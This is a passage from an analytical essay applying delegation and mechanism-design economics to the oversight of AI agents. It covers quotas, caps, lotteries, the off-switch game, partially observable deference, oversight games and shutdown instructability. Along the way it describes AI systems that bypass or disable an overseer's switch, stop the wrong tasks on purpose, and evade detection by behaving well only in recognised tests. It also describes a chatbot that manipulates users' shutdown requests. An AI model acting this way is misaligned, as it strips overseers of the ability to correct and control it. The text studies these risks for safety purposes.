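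Treating nobody gives a payoff of zero. If these were the only two possibilities, the designer would have to be more than 60 per cent sure that the system is aligned before using its report. If the attribute picks out only 1 per cent of patients, the gain and the loss can each be at most 0.01, and the designer can set that limit without estimating how likely misalignment is.

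## Rules that work for many possible preferences

An overseer who cannot estimate an agent's bias can look for a rule that gives her a tolerable result whatever the bias turns out to be. Economists usually judge such a rule by its worst case. They ask which of the possible agents would do the most harm under it, and prefer the rule under which that harm is smallest. Every rule of this kind still requires the overseer to know something, either about the agent or about the decisions. (Figures without a named source are again our own calculations.)

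### Quotas and budgets across many decisions

A school may suspect a teacher of grading too generously or too harshly without knowing which. If the school fixes the number of A's in advance, either kind of teacher will give them to the best students. Frankel (2011) studies rules like this one in *Aligned Delegation*. He calls a rule "aligned delegation" if every agent the overseer considers possible would behave under it exactly as an agent who shared the overseer's preferences would.

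Suppose an agent is running ten tasks and must stop exactly three. As in the shutdown example, 60 per cent of tasks are good, continuing a good task gains 1 and continuing a bad one loses 1, and the agent sees a signal about each task. If the overseer could see the signals, she would stop every task with a signal below 0.4, which is about 35 per cent of them, so stopping three in ten is close to what she would choose.

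An agent that strongly prefers to continue tasks must still stop three, and it will stop the three with the lowest signals. If it had stopped a task with a signal of 0.7 and continued one with a signal of 0.2, it could swap them without changing the number stopped, and the task it continued would be more likely to be good. Any agent that gains more from continuing a good task than a bad one would prefer this swap, however much it likes continuing tasks in general.

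| Arrangement | Value to the overseer per task |
|---|---|
| Every task continues | 0.200 |
| An agent with a bias of 12.5 decides freely | 0.235 |
| The agent must stop exactly three of ten | 0.335 |
| An agent with a bias of 0.5 decides freely | 0.351 |
| The overseer sees every signal and decides | 0.360 |

The quota loses a little because some batches contain more than three tasks worth stopping and others fewer. In return, the overseer gets 0.335 from either agent in the table without knowing which one she has.

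A quota works badly when the overseer is wrong about how many tasks are good. If only 40 per cent are good, she would want to stop six or seven in ten, but the agent must still let seven continue. The value then falls to 0.031 per task, even if the agent shares her preferences completely, whereas letting an agent with a bias of 0.5 decide freely would be worth 0.15. The quota also works badly when the tasks are either all good or all bad, for example because they all attack the same server. Stopping three in ten is then always wrong, and with a 60 per cent chance that all are good, the quota is worth 0.14, less than letting everything run.

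The overseer and agent can also disagree because the agent has to decide about one task before seeing another. In an example adapted from Frankel, the agent must stop one of two tasks and has to decide about the first before it sees the second. Each task is equally likely to look poor, middling or good. Both parties gain 10 from stopping a poor task or continuing a good one. The overseer also gains 9 from stopping a middling task, whereas the agent gains 9 from continuing it. If the first task looks middling, the overseer expects 12.3 from stopping it and 6.3 from stopping the second instead. The agent expects 6.3 from stopping the first and 12.3 from stopping the second. They would agree about which task to stop if the agent could see both before deciding.

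In the running-time model, where losses are squared, Frankel shows that a similar rule works even when runs arrive one at a time. Suppose the agent's bias is the same in every run, but the overseer knows neither its size nor its direction. She gives the agent a total budget of 50 hours for ten runs, and it must use exactly that. For a run of length *a* when the right length is θ, the agent's loss is

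(*a* − θ − *b*)² = (*a* − θ)² − 2*ba* + 2*b*θ + *b*².

The sum of the term −2*ba* over all the runs depends only on the total length, which the budget fixes. The agent cannot affect the last two terms either, so it can only minimise the overseer's own loss.

If the agent knows the facts about all ten runs at the outset, Frankel's formula gives an average loss of 1/120, or 0.0083. If it learns about each run only as the run begins, extending his examples to ten runs gives 0.0244. Both losses are lower than the 0.0293 that the best cap achieves with a known two-hour bias. Full delegation is still better when the bias is below about 55 minutes in the first case and 94 minutes in the second. These figures slightly overstate how well the budget performs, because Frankel lets the agent choose lengths outside the range from zero to ten hours, including negative lengths, which are impossible for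 a real run.

The overseer can introduce a bias of her own by choosing the wrong budget. If the right lengths average seven hours and she allows an average of five, the agent will cut every run by about two hours. This adds 0.04 to her loss, as much as she would lose by fully delegating to an agent with a two-hour bias.

A budget works only if the agent's bias is constant. An agent that prefers moderate lengths could run every task for five hours and stay within the budget. If the agent may also react too strongly or too weakly to the facts, Frankel's overseer fixes the spread of the lengths as well as their total. If she knows only that the agent, like her, wants longer runs where the facts justify them, she can list ten lengths in advance and have the agent rank the tasks. With evenly spaced lengths, her loss is 0.0152 when the agent can see all ten tasks first. Frankel proves that no rule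 has a better worst case than the best ranking rule when the agent's possible preferences include some extreme ones. Payments would not improve the worst case either, because the overseer does not know how the agent trades money against its other aims.

All these rules require the overseer to know how the facts are distributed. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, study an overseer who knows the agent's preferences but guards against every possible joint distribution of the facts. They find that she gains nothing by linking decisions that are sufficiently alike.

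She must also be confident that the agent's preferences point in the same general direction as hers and take the same form in every decision. An agent with one favourite task would protect it by stopping another instead. A hostile agent would stop the three best tasks. In the example with 60 per cent good tasks, that gives −0.031 per task, slightly worse than shutting everything down.

### Narrower limits when the bias is less certain

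When the overseer delegates only one decision, the agent can't trade it off against others, but she can still limit the agent's options. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) works out how much she should limit them. The overseer in this paper is a typical voter who writes a constitution before knowing which politician will hold office. The politician may lean in either direction, and the average lean is zero.

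In Laussel and Long's model, the right policy is equally likely to lie anywhere within ε of a midpoint, and the politician's bias is equally likely to be anything between −τ and τ, with τ smaller than ε. The best constitution sets a floor and a ceiling 2ε − τ apart and lets the politician choose freely between them. In the ten-hour example, the politician may choose between one and nine hours if the bias is up to two hours either way, and between two and eight if it is up to four. The range should narrow as the bias becomes more uncertain, which Laussel and Long call the bias-uncertainty principle. A matching principle is that an overseer who knows less about the right policy should allow a wider range.

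Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, assumes instead that the agent always leans upwards, by an unknown amount. He shows that with squared or steeper losses, the overseer should set a single cap for every kind of agent. With squared losses his formulas put the cap at

*c* = 1 − √(average of *b*²),

as long as no possible bias exceeds *c*. Raising the cap slightly gives the agent more states in which it misses by *b*, but reduces the miss when the right length is ten hours. The formula balances the two.

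If the overseer knows the bias is two hours, the cap is eight hours. If the bias is equally likely to be zero or four hours, the cap falls to about 7 hours 10 minutes, although the average bias is still two hours. Uncertainty lowers the cap because the average of *b*² rises with the spread of the biases.

Tanner also asks whether the overseer could gain by letting the agent choose among several sets of permitted actions, since the choice might reveal the agent's bias. She could not gain with squared losses, but she could gain a little if losses are proportional to the size of the error. In an example based on his, the bias is equally likely to be one hour or four, and the best single cap is 7.5 hours. (Tanner gives seven, which does not agree with his own formula.) The overseer can do slightly better by offering two sets. One permits any length up to 7.5 hours except those between four and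 six, and the other permits any length from four to 7.4 hours.

The less biased agent chooses the menu with the gap because it values short runs, while the more biased agent has no use for them and chooses the other menu. The overseer gains less than half a minute per run from the slightly lower cap on the more biased agent, so a single cap seems good enough for most purposes.

In both papers, the overseer needs probabilities for the bias, which are hard to estimate for a new AI system. For Tanner's cap she needs only the average of *b*², but a few trial runs may not reveal even that.

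### A default, a gap and a lottery

An overseer may have no idea how likely the different states are, for instance when an agent starts on an unfamiliar kind of work. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and measures each rule by the largest average loss it produces in any state.

Without randomness, if she allows the agent even one action *x* between *b* and 1 + *b*, it will choose exactly *x* in the state *x* − *b*, and she will lose *b*². If she ignores the agent and fixes five hours, her worst possible loss is 0.25. He and colleagues conclude that without a lottery she should delegate fully when the bias is below five hours and fix the action when it is above. A cap at 1 − *b* also keeps the loss at or below *b*², so when the bias is below five hours, adding the cap does not increase her worst-case loss.

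A lottery can do better. In their example, *b* is one half, or five hours, and the worst loss without a lottery is 0.25. With probability one third, the overseer fixes the length at 2.5 hours. With probability two thirds, she lets the agent choose anything between five and ten hours. If the right length is zero, her average loss is

1/3 × (1/4)² + 2/3 × (1/2)² = 3/16,

or 0.1875. The loss is the same when the right length is five hours or ten, and smaller everywhere else. The fixed length limits the damage from an agent that wants too much when little is needed, while the free range lets it respond when a lot is needed.

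The best rule of this kind has a default action that is always available and a forbidden gap just above it. Beyond the gap there is sometimes a range of free choice, with randomly drawn ends. The default is

*a*₀ = *b*(1 − ½ · *e*^(1 − 1/*b*)),

and the worst loss is its square. At a bias of five hours, the default is about 4 hours 5 minutes and the gap runs to about 5 hours 55 minutes. When the right length is zero, the agent's ideal is five hours, exactly halfway between the two edges, so it stays at the default. Without the gap it would move up a little every time. The worst loss falls to 0.166.

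He and colleagues describe a practical version that resembles an approval procedure. The overseer draws the lower end of the range at random and announces it. The agent then either accepts the default or applies for the range. If it applies, a second lottery decides whether it gets the range or must take the default. The agent must see the lower end before applying, because otherwise it would judge the lottery as a whole and could make different choices.

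The overseer does not need to know the bias exactly. He and his colleagues prove that the same rule still gives the best worst-case result when she knows only that the agent leans upwards by at most *b*. The actual bias can be anything from zero to *b* and can vary with the facts in any way. She must still know the range in which the right action lies, and she must stick to the result of the lottery.

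The lottery is hardly worth using when the bias is small. With a limit of two hours, it reduces the worst loss only from 0.0400 under full delegation to 0.0393. An overseer who has reason to think that all lengths are about equally likely will do better on average with an ordinary cap than with the lottery.

### Limiting what the agent can influence

The rules so far restrict the agent's actions. Fudenberg and Liang instead restrict the information available to an AI system that only reports and may be helpful or hostile. In the treatment example from the previous section, where 40 per cent of patients need treatment, an attribute that splits patients 40–60 can give the designer a payoff anywhere from 0.4 to −0.6 per patient.

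Fudenberg and Liang call this the trust point, because a helpful system can pick out exactly the patients who need treatment. At the distrust point, the system gets no attribute and the designer relies on what she already knows, which here means treating nobody.

Between the two, she can use an attribute that picks out a smaller group. She treats a group only if the system reports that at least half of its members need treatment, and the system's reports must add up to the known total. Suppose the attribute separates 10 per cent of patients from the other 90 per cent. Even if the system claims that all the patients who need treatment are in the larger group, they would make up only 40 of every 90 patients there, so she will not treat that group. A false report can therefore affect only the smaller group, and the payoff lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

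This protection ends when the smaller group reaches 20 per cent. The system can then claim that half of the remaining 80 per cent need treatment, and the worst case drops from about −0.2 to −0.4. Fudenberg and Liang show that when between one third and two thirds of a group need treatment, the designer's best options lie on two straight lines that meet at what they call the hedge point, where she gives the system some influence but avoids the steep part of the trade-off. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds need treatment, her best options lie on a single line from trust to distrust.

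The designer's choice depends on how likely she thinks the system is to be helpful. If she weighs only the best and worst cases and uses a two-way split, she should give the system nothing when that probability is below one half. Between one half and two thirds, she should use a group just under 20 per cent, and above two thirds, the full 40–60 split. If half of the patients needed treatment, the trust point would be the best choice whenever that probability exceeds one half. This fits Fudenberg and Liang's finding that an increasingly pessimistic designer relies on the system longest where need is evenly balanced.

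This approach requires her to know the overall share who need treatment and to control what the system can see. A lab could do something similar by letting a monitoring system's report matter only for runs that trip a rare alarm. If one run in a hundred trips it, false reports can change at most one decision in a hundred. But the limit on harm also assumes that every mistake does equal harm. One wrongly approved run could do more damage than a thousand wrongly stopped ones, so a lab would have to limit what each run can do as well as how many runs the monitoring system can influence.

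Restricting information contains a hostile system without identifying it. According to Fudenberg and Liang's brief account, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead try to detect it. Their overseer tests the AI system without revealing whether a task is real. A misaligned system may reveal itself during a test, and fear of detection may also make it behave well on real tasks. If the system has imperfect recall and the overseer can run enough tests, she does as well as if there were no misalignment problem.

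Running more tests makes misbehaviour easier to detect. If a system misbehaves in 5 per cent of tests, independently each time, there is about a 92 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in 50 tests. But a system that can tell tests from real tasks can avoid detection by behaving well in every test, so the overseer needs to know that her tests are convincing. The theory cannot establish whether current models can recognise tests, because that depends on the trained systems themselves.

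### Which of these conditions an AI overseer could meet

Large sets of similar decisions are common, for example in a lab's test runs or a coding agent's requests for permission. People could check a random sample to estimate the share of bad cases, then use that estimate to set a quota. This would work well for ordinary failures, such as tasks that have stopped making progress.

A quota works poorly against rare, serious failures. If on average one run in 10,000 attacks a real company, and the rule stops exactly one run in each batch of 10,000, about a quarter of batches would contain two or more attacks, and all but one of those attacks would continue. A system that wanted the attacks to succeed would also choose a different run to stop. A quota corrects an agent that is generally too inclined to continue, but an overseer who fears deliberate misconduct cannot rely on the agent to identify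 the worst run.

Software can also enforce limits by cutting off a run at a fixed time or refusing access to a network. Irregular's open network shows that the overseer has to test such limits before relying on them. With a lottery, an agent that can restart its run could draw again until it gets a wide range, so the system that draws the range would also have to keep a record the agent cannot reset.

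A reliable bound on the bias is much harder to get. An agent rewarded in training for finished work will plausibly run too long, but it may also abandon difficult tasks too early, and He and colleagues' main rule does not allow for a downward bias. Tests can reveal a large bias but cannot rule out a larger one in untested situations. The overseer could choose a very cautious bound, but then she gets little from the agent's information. With a bound of nine hours in the ten-hour example, the best lottery has a worst loss of 0.247, compared with 0.25 if she fixes the length at five hours and never consults the agent.

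## When the agent chooses whether to defer

In the models so far, the overseer chose the arrangement. But a capable software agent may be able to act before anyone approves, or to disable the control that would stop it, so the arrangement also depends on what the agent does. *Deference* is an agent's choice to wait for the overseer's decision when it could act on its own. AI researchers have mostly studied it in models where the agent has the same objective as the overseer but is unsure what that objective is.

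Shared payoffs assume away the conflict that drives the economic models. An agent without a bias has no reason to exaggerate, and an overseer who knows this has no reason to discount its reports or cap its actions. The two still have to work out which of them is more likely to be right and what each can tell the other. So the results below apply to an agent whose designers have already given it the right goal, and they become less reliable the further a real system is from that. (Figures without a named source are again our own calculations.)

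### The off-switch game

Almost any goal seems to give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows *U*. The robot has only a probability distribution over *U*, but its payoff is always the same as hers.

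Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Waiting has an expected value 4 higher than acting, because it avoids the possible loss, and 6 higher than switching off, because it keeps the possible gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait as its advantage over the better of the two alternatives, so the incentive here is 4. They prove that if the human is rational, this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, waiting gains it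 only 0.1.

The result depends on the human's choice being informative. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to lightning, which also turns machines off whatever they were about to do. They contrast their approach with earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who tried to modify an agent's utility function to make it accept shutdown. That method could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

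### An overseer who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which is less than the 2 from acting once *e* exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the agent thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, it waits only while *e* is below 1 − *p*. In other words, it defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 95 per cent sure would bypass an overseer who errs 6 per cent of the time.

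An overseer gives the agent a reason to bypass her only if she sometimes stops good actions. If she never does, waiting is at least as good as acting, even if she approves some bad actions. When an overseer catches 13.6 per cent of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, an agent with *p* at 0.6 does better without her once she stops more than about 9 per cent of good ones. For an agent that is 95 per cent sure, the threshold is 0.7 per cent.

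Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth *U* with probability

π(*U*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)),

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 5, she errs about 12 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake and about 45 per cent when only 1 is. An agent with *p* at 0.6 should then wait for her in the first case and act in the second.

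If the agent's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*),

where π′ is the slope of π and *C* is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly her choice responds to *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

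An agent that knows little about what people want proposes worse actions, so designers should not simply make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its stated uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

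### When the payoffs are not quite shared

Ryan Carey questioned these foundations in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a human while learning from her behaviour what she wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues credit Carey with relaxing the assumption that the two sides' payoffs are identical. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) cite the 2018 paper for the point that a CIRL agent may ignore instructions if its prior beliefs are inaccurate.

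To add the first problem to the example, suppose the agent gains an extra *c* whenever the action goes ahead. With a perfect overseer, it still waits unless *c* is above 10, because at lower values it never gains from an action she would stop. The threshold for bypassing her falls to about 7.1 if she errs 10 per cent of the time, and to about 2.2 if she errs 30 per cent of the time. A conflict of interest that is harmless with a good overseer may therefore lead the agent to bypass a poor one.

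An inaccurate prior can do similar damage without any conflict over goals. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, the overseer errs 10 per cent of the time, and the agent wrongly believes that the probability is 0.95. The agent expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from waiting, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5 for waiting. The agent's mistaken belief leads it not to consult the overseer, who could have corrected the mistake.

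Deference also depends on the agent having no better way to learn what the human wants, because its uncertainty gives it a reason to seek information, and she is only one possible source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, her decision about the switch is the only source of this information. If the agent could disable the switch, study her past messages and then decide with fewer errors than she would, it would prefer to do that.

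If the overseer and the agent have the same payoffs and beliefs, she would be content to let the agent choose when to ask, since it would ask exactly when she would want it to. Letting the agent choose is itself a form of delegation, so if their payoffs or beliefs differ, it carries the risks described in the earlier sections.

### Does the agent want to learn, and will it hear correctly?

The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem in expected-utility theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their own reasoning exactly analogous to Good's. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an AI agent may not meet the theorem's assumptions, and that it may misread the human even if it does value learning.

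Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one may refuse evidence because it could be misleading. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent might realise that it could update incorrectly. Neth cites his own proof that if an agent assigns any positive probability to such a failure, it can sometimes rationally reject free information.

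This objection seems weaker against the original game than against the general idea. If the human is always right, waiting is at least as good as acting whatever *U* turns out to be, because she allows every good action and stops every bad one, for a payoff of zero. She makes the decision, so the agent doesn't have to update anything. An agent that worries about the worst case should therefore wait too. The objection has more force when the agent has to interpret an answer and then decide what to do, as an assistant working from written replies usually does.

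Neth's second objection is about misunderstanding, and he illustrates it with an example adapted from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In the first version, Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because Alice accepts 60 per cent of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. In the second version, the range is −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking has almost no advantage.

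If Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" or the reverse, asking remains better in the first version until this happens more than about 31 per cent of the time. In the second, booking without asking becomes better at an error rate of just over 1.2 per cent.

Rob might still ask in the second version, since asking is free. But if the error rate were 2 per cent and Rob heard "no", it would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 and would go ahead. About 84 per cent of the refusals it heard would be genuine, but Alice loses only 5 on average from a booking she dislikes and gains 45 from one she likes. An agent that values learning can therefore ask a question and still overrule the answer.

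An off switch should not depend on how the agent interprets a message. A control that cuts the power or ends the process avoids this dependence, provided the agent has not disabled it.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human has all the relevant information, but an AI agent may come across a fact its overseer has not seen. Garber and colleagues keep the shared payoffs and assume that both sides are rational, but let each see only part of the facts. They find that the best policy can require the agent to act without asking.

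Their example is an agent that has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the code is of the legacy kind, which works on version 1.0, or the modern kind, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero. Running it has these payoffs:

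| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human knows only which version she has. She refuses on version 1.0, where approval is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Her choices are worth 1 on average across both versions.

The agent can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. The average is then

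(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The whole improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0. The code would have worked, but a human who could not rule out a crash would have refused it. The agent knows that legacy code never crashes the computer, so it can risk running it without knowing the version. For modern code, the agent needs the human's knowledge of the version.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
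|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | 0.50 |
| The agent always waits for the human | 1.00 |
| The agent runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| Either side first tells the other what it has seen | 2.00 |

A good agent may therefore bypass a rational overseer for her benefit. From outside, she could not easily tell this agent from one that bypasses her because it wants something else.

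Garber and colleagues also show that one side can safely make the whole decision if it has all the useful information that the other has, even if it doesn't know everything. They call the agent's observation *redundant* if it reveals nothing more about the relevant facts to someone who already has the human's observation. In that case, the agent can always wait without lowering the best achievable payoff. If the human's observation is redundant in the same sense, the agent never needs to wait.

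The original off-switch game is the first of these cases. The result requires the overseer to use the information the agent has seen, so a complete log of an AI agent's work does not create the same situation if she only skims its several thousand lines.

Between these two extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with an example that has three equally likely versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two equally likely kinds of code (A and B).

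| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit, she approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The agent always waits, and the average is 1. If she sees the full number, she also approves on version 1.1, so the pair can gain from code B there. But she then refuses code A on version 1.0, where it helps, and approves it on version 1.1, where it does harm. The agent therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, and the average rises to 4/3.

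These policies are best when the human and the agent each anticipate the other's behavior, which may be unrealistic. An earlier version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), proves that finding them is computationally hard in general. Both versions also consider a human who infers nothing from the agent's decision to wait. In one example, giving this human more information lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. The extra information leads her to refuse in a situation where one of two possible proposals would do harm, although the agent would have withheld the harmful one. An agent that shares her goal could therefore have a reason to keep her less informed.

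### What full and partial reports do

In the file-deletion game, one word is enough to reach the maximum of 2. If the agent says "legacy" or "modern", the human can make every decision correctly, and if she instead says which version she has, the agent can. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a side with enough distinct messages to describe everything it might have seen can leave the whole decision to the other side. The agent can therefore always defer if it can report fully, and it never needs to defer if the human can.

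If payoffs are shared and the agent reports fully, it doesn't matter which side decides. An overseer who doubts that the payoffs are shared can therefore require the agent to report and wait. If her doubts are unfounded, she loses only the time this takes. If the agent couldn't send messages, requiring it to defer in the file-deletion game would lower the payoff by 0.75.

Truthful reporting is in the agent's own interest here, unlike in the models with a known bias. Both sides still need to know what the messages mean, and Garber and colleagues ensure this by considering only the best pair of policies.

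A communication channel too narrow for a full report can both raise the payoff and lead the agent to defer less. Suppose an agent has written one of three patches, and only the overseer knows which of four systems will receive it. All twelve combinations of patch and system are equally likely.

| | Patch X | Patch Y | Patch Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1** | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| **System 2** | −10 | +5 | −2 |
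| **System 3** | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| **System 4** | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the agent does best to wait every time. The overseer approves only on system 4, and the average is 30/12, or 2.5.

If the agent can send one of two messages, it should use them to distinguish X from Y, because confusing them loses 10. That leaves no message for Z. If Z shared a message with Y, the overseer would approve Z on system 2, where it does slight harm, and refuse it on system 3, where it helps, so the agent does better to install Z at once. The average rises to 39/12, or 3.25, but the agent now waits in only two thirds of cases. A third message would let it report everything and go back to always waiting, for an average of 43/12, or about 3.58.

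This example changes the numbers in one from the 2024 version. There, always waiting in fact ties with the policy that Garber and colleagues describe as best. Here, the best policy that always waits gets 38/12, so insisting on deference lowers the payoff by only 1/12. An overseer might well accept that loss in case the agent's goals differ from hers. She could also widen the channel until the agent has no reason to act alone.

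The earlier version calls the agent a robot, *R*, and the later one calls it an assistant, *A*. The result on full reporting is Corollary 5.6 in the earlier version and Corollary 5.7 in the later one. The result on limited messages is Proposition 5.7 in the earlier version and Proposition 5.8 in the later one.

### When asking has a price

All of this assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff. If waiting reduces it by *k* in the first example, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* − *k*, and the agent acts once 10*e* + *k* exceeds 4. A smaller *k* is enough to make a confident agent act without asking. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, even a perfect overseer improves the average payoff by only 0.5, so the agent acts whenever *k* is above 0.5. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if getting human feedback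 does not reduce the payoff.

*The Oversight Game* builds these costs into a repeated interaction. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone (*play*) or *ask*, and at the same time the human chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees. The game gives her no override when the agent plays because it is designed to study what would make an agent submit to oversight voluntarily.

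The main results cover Markov potential games. In these games, when only one player changes its policy, that player's long-run value changes by the same amount as a single function that both players share. This prevents some conflicts, but the human's value can also include a separate term that depends on what the agent does. *The Oversight Game* therefore also assumes that asking is a burden. Under both conditions, if the agent gains by acting more autonomously, the human does not lose.

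In a second result, the two sides share a reward that penalises unsafe actions and interaction costs. One pair of policies then avoids unsafe actions with the least oversight of any safe pair, and neither side gains by switching to another safe policy. *The Oversight Game* treats these conditions as specifications that a designer must meet when setting costs and penalties. To use the guarantee to judge whether an existing agent can be trusted with more autonomy, an overseer would first have to show that the agent's incentives have the required structure, which is much of what she is trying to find out.

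In a grid-world simulation, a pretrained agent's usual route crossed lava that had appeared after its training. The simulated human did not know the goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent learned to ask for oversight near the lava, the human learned to provide it there, and the pair completed the task without a violation. In the main test, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the human on tasks that involved software tools. Oversight reduced safety violations there too, but the two models were trained together, so the result does not show how well oversight by a person would work.

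*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information to this interface. Only the human knows what she values, and only the agent knows how good its proposed action is. The game is a "contextual bandit" because each round brings a new situation that does not depend on earlier actions, although both sides' beliefs carry over.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the move is worth +430 to the operator. If a bracket is broken, it is worth −840. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken, but the operator knows only that this happens 30 per cent of the time. She expects

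0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

from letting the robot proceed, so she would trust it. Asking costs 100. If she would answer a question on the basis of her original beliefs, she would let the robot proceed anyway, so it saves the 100 and pulls the item. The stack is then likely to fall, although both sides would have wanted to stop.

They could avoid this if they agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question would then warn her, and she would stop the move. The robot gives only a 50 per cent chance that she has the preferences described here, so it expects stopping to save half of 840, or 420. That is still well above the 100 that asking costs. Compared with never asking, Tong puts the average gain at 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96.

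In the economic models, reports were vague or ignored because of a conflict of interest. Here there is no such conflict, and the robot's question fails as a warning because the operator does not read it as one. Tong finds that repeated rounds can help in two ways. The operator can learn from the outcomes of earlier actions, or the robot can ask even when it expects no immediate response, so that the operator takes the signal into account in the next round.

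The rarer hazards are, the more selective the robot has to be about asking. If 30 per cent of moves are hazardous, the human should still treat a question as a reason to stop even when the robot also asks before up to 84 per cent of safe moves. If only one move in a hundred were hazardous, the limit would be about 2 per cent. An agent that asks permission for almost everything therefore needs a separate message to warn of a rare danger.

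### Stopping when told and judging when to stop

An overseer might want an agent that stops whenever she tells it to, or one that recognises for itself when it should stop. Carey and Everitt define these as separate properties. Their definitions apply to any agent, whether or not it maximises a payoff or shares the human's goal.

They call the first property *shutdown instructability*, and it has three parts.

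- The agent is obedient. If the human asks for shutdown, the agent and any further agents it has created shut down.
- The agent ensures that the human is vigilant, which means that she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing is worse than stopping.
- The agent is cautious. Shutting it down does not leave her below a neutral level of welfare on average.

The third condition prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. If shutting the agent down would cause a disaster, even a vigilant human might never ask it to shut down, and its obedience would not help her.

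Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties gives the human at least the neutral level of welfare on average. Whenever she can see that continuing is worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, given what she knows. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down gives at least the neutral level.

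The second property is *shutdown alignment*, which an agent has if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have to ask it to, whether or not she asks. This suits work that nobody can supervise constantly, but it does not preserve the human's control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates a user's requests to end the conversation, works out what the user wants, and then does the opposite of what the user requests. It is shutdown aligned because it stops in the right cases, but the user's instructions no longer control it in any normal sense.

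The robot in the off-switch game defers because it expects the human's decision to be better than its own. An agent can also obey without making that comparison, for example because its makers trained it to stop on request. This obedience would not disappear just because the agent became more confident, though it might fail for other reasons.

Obedience and shutdown alignment also require different evidence. A tester can check obedience by giving the shutdown instruction in many situations, including ones where the agent has a reason to continue. To check shutdown alignment, she has to know which tasks should have been stopped, and she may not if the agent has seen more than she has. Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown instructability is a joint property of an agent and a particular human. An obedient agent that is shutdown instructable with an attentive tester may not be with someone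 who approves requests without reading them.

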